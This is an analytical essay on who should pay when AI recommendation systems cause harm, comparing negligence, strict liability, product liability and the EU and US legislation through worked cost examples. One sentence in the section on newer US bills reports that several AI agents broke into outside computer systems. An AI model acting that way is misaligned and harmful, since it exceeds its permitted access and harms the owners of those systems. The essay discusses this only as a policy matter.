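Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions by statute in 2024, but the Act did not change the presumption that computers work correctly. That presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform it. Asking prosecutors to prove that every device works would burden thousands of trials that rely on text messages or breath tests. It would be much less work to make whoever relies on a system's output disclose its known faults, which defendants can rarely discover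 themselves.

### An arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had compared a still from the shop's security video with a database of photographs and proposed an old driving-licence photo of him. The police report on the match carried a warning that it was an "investigative lead only" and not grounds for arrest. A detective then showed Williams's photo, with five others, to a security consultant who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams. After the arrest, police held him for about 30 hours.

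The software had only made a recommendation, and people had made every decision after it. The line-up repeated the software's search, though it looked like a separate check, because the consultant's task was also to find the man who most resembled the thief.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial-recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must train officers in the technology's risks and audit cases since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

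Responsibility sensibly fell on the city, although a settlement is not a finding of liability and $300,000 is a small sum for a large city. The detective had time to look for other evidence and deserved criticism, but disciplining him alone would have made him a moral crumple zone and left his colleagues with the same weak procedure. The city could change that procedure and had to. Detectives now need evidence against a suspect that did not come from the software before they act on a match.

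## Which liability rules would close the gap

Robert Williams and Robodebt's victims had to go to court before anyone compensated them. A liability rule can set in advance who pays for a wrong recommendation and what the victim must prove. It can require payment even when nobody deserves blame, so it may close the gap in compensation without closing the gap in culpability that philosophers describe. It also gives organisations a reason to prevent mistakes, because they would have to pay for them.

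### Six rules compared

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Who pays | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, a loss and a link between them | Whoever was careless | Rewards precautions a court would think reasonable |
| Strict liability | A loss and its cause | Whoever the law names | Rewards any precaution that saves that party money |
| Employer-style liability | An error that a competent employee would have avoided | The deployer | Rewards choosing and supervising a system well |
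| Product liability | A defect, a loss and a link between them | The developer | Rewards better design but not better review |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | For a fund, a loss and its link to the system | Everyone who pays premiums or levies | Depends on whether riskier users pay more |
| Shared liability | Whatever the underlying rule requires | Developer and deployer | Gives both a reason to be careful, but perhaps too weak a one |

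Negligence is the usual starting point. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand treated skipping a precaution as careless if it would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. To argue this, a claimant at the hypothetical benefits office would need to know how long the officer spent on her file, how often the system is wrong and what a better version would have cost. Only the office and its contractor have this information. She would also recover nothing in negligence if both of them had taken reasonable care.

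Under strict liability, she would have to show only that the office stopped a payment she was entitled to. The office would still have a reason to take sensible precautions, because each one would reduce what it has to pay.

Employer-style liability extends the old rule that a company pays when its employee carelessly injures someone while working. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a similar rule for organisations that use a machine in place of a human assistant. Software cannot be careless, so the group would judge its performance against a person's or, once machines do better than people, against that of comparable machines. A court might ask whether a competent caseworker would have taken one returned letter as proof that a claimant had moved abroad. This rule suits decision support because the claimant would not have to prove whether the officer or the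 software made the mistake, though she would lose if a competent caseworker would have made it too.

Insurance guarantees that there is money to pay a claim, while a fund can pay even if nobody is liable. Since 1988, the United States has compensated people injured by vaccines from such a fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents on each dose for most vaccines. But an agency has little reason to slow down if it pays the same premium as a more careful one. An insurer could charge the hasty agency more if it could see how long officers spend on each file.

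If the developer and deployer are "jointly and severally" liable, the victim can collect the whole sum from either of them, and they divide the cost between themselves afterwards. If each owes only its own share, the victim has to pursue both and loses part of her compensation if one is bankrupt.

### The price of a wrongful stop

Suppose each wrongful stop costs the claimant €2,000, and an hour of review costs the office €40. At 20 seconds a case, the officer lets through 70 wrongful stops a month, at a total cost of about €140,200, almost all of which falls on the claimants. At ten minutes a case, she lets through 20, and the total cost is about €46,700.

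Now suppose the contractor could improve the software so that 40 of its 1,000 monthly recommendations are wrong instead of 100, and the officer's catch rates stay the same. The officer catches 30% of the errors at the fast pace, which leaves 28 wrongful stops a month, and 80% at the slow pace, which leaves 8. The table shows the total monthly cost if the fix costs €30,000 or €20,000 a month.

| | No fix | Fix for €30,000 | Fix for €20,000 |
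|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review | €140,200 | €86,200 | €76,200 |
| Careful review | €46,700 | €52,700 | €42,700 |

The fix prevents 42 wrongful stops if review is quick, making it worth €84,000, but only 12 if review is careful, making it worth €24,000. Careful review alone is therefore cheapest if the fix costs €30,000, but adding the fix is worthwhile if it costs €20,000.

This complicates a negligence claim. The office is plainly careless to allow only 20 seconds, since allowing ten minutes would cost it about €6,400 more and prevent €100,000 of harm. But whether the contractor is careless in refusing to spend €30,000 depends on how the office uses the contractor's product.

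Even with careful review, 20 people a month lose €2,000 each. Under a negligence rule, they would probably bear that €40,000 loss themselves, because the office took reasonable care. Strict liability would make the office compensate them but would give it no reason to change its methods.

### Officer, agency or developer

If the officer had to pay, she would owe €140,000 a month at the fast pace, about 21 times what a full month of her work costs the office. She could not pay that, and she does not set the pace. Her safest course would be to refuse every recommendation, including the 900 correct ones. She does control her attention. If she approved everything unread, wrongful stops would rise from 70 to 100 and claimants would lose another €60,000, but ordinary workplace discipline can deal with that inattention.

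If the agency had to pay, it would compare €140,200 with €46,700 and give her ten minutes. It would also buy the fix at €20,000, but not at €30,000. If the contractor never mentioned that a fix was possible, the agency would miss a saving of only €4,000 a month.

Making the contractor alone pay works much worse. The office would bear only the cost of review, so it would choose 20-second reviews. The contractor would buy the fix even at €30,000 to reduce the claims against it, and the total would be €86,200, almost twice the minimum. The contractor could instead pay the office to review carefully, which would be far cheaper, but it would need a way to check that officers took the time.

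In this example, the best rule makes the agency compensate claimants and lets it recover from the contractor any losses that a reasonable fix would have prevented. A contractor that refused a €20,000 fix would owe the agency €24,000, so it would make the fix. If the fix cost €30,000, refusing would be reasonable and the contractor would owe nothing. An equal split would be simpler but less effective. The contractor would pay €1,000 for each wrongful stop, so the fix would save it only €12,000 and it would refuse even at €20,000. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), which concerns systems that act autonomously, calls for more work on combining different approaches.

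The case for making developers pay is stronger when they have many customers. If ten such offices used the same software and one €30,000 fix served them all, it would prevent 120 wrongful stops a month even with careful review, for a benefit of €240,000. No single office would want to pay the whole €30,000, and each might wait for another to pay.

These results also assume that claimants collect what they are owed. A generous liability rule does little to encourage careful review if people don't know they have a claim. Careful review saves the agency money only if at least about one victim in 15 receives compensation. UnitedHealth's patients appealed about 0.2% of denials, according to their complaint. If the same share of benefits claimants were paid, careful review would save the agency €200 a month in compensation but cost it €6,400.

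### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has mainly strengthened claims against developers. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

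The Directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

A developer may still argue that a recommendation is not a product, since the recitals to the European Union's new rules state that "information" is not one. The EU's Court of Justice applied this idea under the old rules in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The argument looks weaker for a diagnostic system, because according to the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution",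 and such software produces recommendations when it runs.

Suppose a hospital's software marks a scan as clear, a doctor agrees, and the patient's cancer goes untreated. The patient must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

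If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand. The court must presume that the software was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, or if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight could become such a rule when it takes effect.

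Once the claimant has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. This lower standard matters most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact. The developer can rebut each presumption.

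The tool claim gives the developer little defence against this patient. Under the Directive, the developer cannot pay her less because somebody else's act or omission, such as the doctor's, contributed to the harm. It can only try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. It may also argue that the software was not defective because it was safe enough for use under a doctor's supervision. But courts must consider foreseeable use, which under the recitals includes lapses of concentration, and automation bias is at least as easy to foresee. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe, and no contract can remove the patient's right to compensation.

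Manufacturers would also find it harder to defend a learning machine such as Matthias's lift. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer that has measured its system's error rate will struggle to argue this.

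The Directive leaves out much of the harm that recommendations cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves, so a benefits claimant cannot use it to recover a stopped payment. If the stop made her clinically depressed, she could in principle claim for the illness, but she would have to persuade a court that a program for checking entitlements lacked "safety", not just accuracy. Under the same rules, Robert Williams could not have claimed for his 30 hours in a Detroit cell without a recognised injury.

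The Directive mostly does not cover deployers either. A hospital that leaves its doctors no time to check the software is not liable under the Directive, though it may be under national negligence law. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and puts it into service. It probably also counts as one if it built the software itself, since the recitals mention products made for publicly funded services. Companies cannot claim under the Directive for harm they suffer, and it does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

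Victims may also have to wait for their governments to adopt the Directive. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five, including Spain, with no public progress. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country passes its own law, so a patient in a late country may have to rely on the old rules or seek damages from the state for the delay. The national laws will also differ. For instance, Finland will not let developers argue that the defect was undiscoverable, and both Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding test than "excessive" difficulty.

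### The directive that would have skipped advice

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to go with the product rules. A Council of the European Union text describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The directive would have helped people suing deployers by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. If a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

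The proposal would have done little about recommendations, however. Under one of its recitals, it did not need to cover harm from a human decision when an AI system "only provided information or advice" that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that such harm is no harder to trace than harm without AI. This reasoning treats the AI as just a tool, and it is wrong in the case of the officer with 20 seconds. Her approval is easy to trace, but a claimant needs the contractor's test results and the office's workload records to find out why it was wrong.

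The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. A claimant suing a deployer for carelessness must use the ordinary law of her own country.

### The AI LEAD Act and other American bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by AI sue in federal court. Its findings state that AI products "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans to software-based systems", which contradicts the usual description of AI as a mere aid. The bill covers any software that can make or facilitate "recommendations" and counts financial and reputational injury as harm. A benefits claimant could therefore use it to seek compensation that the European Directive denies her.

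The claimant could win against a developer by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect. To prove defective design, she would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as, perhaps, a version that marked the cases with the oldest data. The rule on warnings is less helpful to her, because a developer need not warn of a risk that is "open and obvious" to the product's user, who here is the officer. She could lose this part of her case because the officer knew the system made mistakes, even if she never saw the screen herself.

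The bill is much more lenient towards deployers. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and using it as the developer intended is never misuse. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is present and able to pay. In the benefits example, this would tend to lead to the €86,200 outcome, where the software is better but the officer still has 20 seconds.

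The contractor could try to avoid that by stating that its system is intended for reviews of at least ten minutes, so that anything faster would be misuse. This instruction would be useful if the office followed it. But if the contractor sold the system as a way to handle 1,000 cases in a morning, a court should treat the instruction like a disclaimer that nobody could follow. The claimant might also sue the office for negligence under state law, which would remain available unless it conflicted with the bill.

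Hawley defended the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* by comparing AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg objects in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the bill would cover harm that occurred before its enactment, which may be unfair to developers who could not have planned for it. This objection is sound for strict liability but weaker for conduct that was already negligent under state law.

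The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In March 2026, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of almost 300 pages that included very similar liability rules.

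Newer bills focus on AI agents, which act on their own, after several agents broke into outside computer systems. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

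A law about agents that break into a bank would not help someone whose payment stopped because an officer approved a recommendation. Congress could leave that person worse off by overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft would do this while imposing a duty of care on AI firms. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. A duty that only an official can enforce would not compensate the people harmed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier House draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years.

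One of the state laws at stake is California's AB 316, in force since January 2026. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. That defence is the reverse of claiming that the system was only a tool. A contractor in California can still argue that an officer approved the recommendation, because the law preserves defences about causation and other people's fault.

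### Defendants who cannot pay or cannot be sued

At the fast pace, the benefits contractor would face claims of €1.68 million a year. If it had only €500,000, it would go bankrupt in under four months and later victims would get nothing. It would also have less reason to be careful, since it could not lose more than it had.

The AI LEAD Act would let victims sue the deployer if the developer is insolvent. This rule would help compensate victims and also encourage care, because agencies would have to check a contractor's finances before buying from it. The European Directive only permits countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. Compulsory insurance would be more dependable, provided insurers were willing to cover systems with little claims history.

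Governments can usually pay damages, but the law often protects them from being sued. The United States has given up part of its immunity from negligence claims, but not for policy choices or combat. A federal agency might argue that giving officers 20 seconds per file was a policy choice about its budget.

The AI LEAD Act could reduce this protection, perhaps unintentionally. It defines a "person" to include government entities, and in 2024 the Supreme Court let a borrower sue a federal lender over a false credit report because the credit-reporting law contained a similar definition. State agencies would probably keep their constitutional immunity from private claims for damages. The bill applies to deployers that use a system for "personal or commercial use" or on behalf of others, and it is unclear whether that includes a benefits office or an army.

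Companies that supply the government can have their own protection from liability. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia because he could not open the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

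Under this test, Palantir's defence in the case of Maven would depend on who decided that the platform need not check the age of its data. Palantir would have a good defence if the Pentagon had specified that, knowing the danger, but a much weaker one if Palantir designed the feature itself and the Pentagon simply bought it. The requirement to warn usefully gives contractors a reason to report faults, but a family in Minab would gain nothing from a warning that commanders ignored.

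Contractors have another defence when the harm occurs in combat. Relatives of some passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992. It reasoned that the exception for combat meant the military owed the passengers no duty of care, and that allowing suits against its suppliers would create one indirectly. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, but it makes a product claim over a military target list very hard to win. Under a scheme such as Crootof's war torts, the state would owe payment regardless of fault, which would avoid the problem.

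### Systems that reduce error

Developers and some commentators fear that liability will keep useful systems off the market. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group in Europe has asked the Commission to clarify the new presumptions. Participants at a meeting in March 2026 warned of more litigation.

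The concern that liability will discourage the use of safer software is reasonable if the law treats software more harshly than the people it assists. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 100 cancers a year and are careless in 20 of those cases, so the hospital pays for 20. A new system reduces the misses to 60, but its developer must pay for all of them. The compensation bill triples even though 40 fewer patients are harmed. If the developer adds that cost to the price, the hospital may decide not to buy the system and continue to miss 100 cancers a year.

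Lowering the developer's liability is one solution, but it would leave most of the 60 patients without compensation. It would be better to apply the same rule whether or not software is used. A hospital that had to pay for every missed cancer would pay for 60 cases instead of 100 once it adopted the system, which would give it a strong reason to buy it. New Zealand comes close to this, since its public accident scheme compensates many injuries from medical treatment regardless of who was at fault. The drawback is that someone has to pay for errors that currently go uncompensated, and for a public hospital or a benefits office that means taxpayers.

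Liability rules should deter the use of some systems. If the benefits software saves the office money only because claimants bear €140,000 of losses a month, a rule that makes it too expensive to use with a 20-second review is working as intended.

### What a payment leaves open

The rules that compensate victims most easily also tend to reveal the least about who was at fault. In a negligence trial, the court has to examine how long the officer had, who set that time and what the contractor knew. Under strict liability, the claimant can win without the court examining any of this. If the office's insurer pays, the manager who set the time at 20 seconds may not hear about the claim unless the premium rises.

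Negligence still isn't the better rule, because most such cases settle without producing those findings. Robodebt's first settlement, for example, did not establish what officials had known. Strict liability may even make candour easier, since an agency that must pay anyway has less to gain from hiding how the mistake happened.

Compensation therefore needs to come with a separate duty to explain. An agency that reverses a stop could be required to tell the claimant what the system recommended, which data it used and how long the officer spent on her file. It could also publish the monthly totals, with the name of the official who set the review time. This information would give a claimant, a journalist or a parliamentary committee a place to start investigating, though it would not prove that the official deserved blame.
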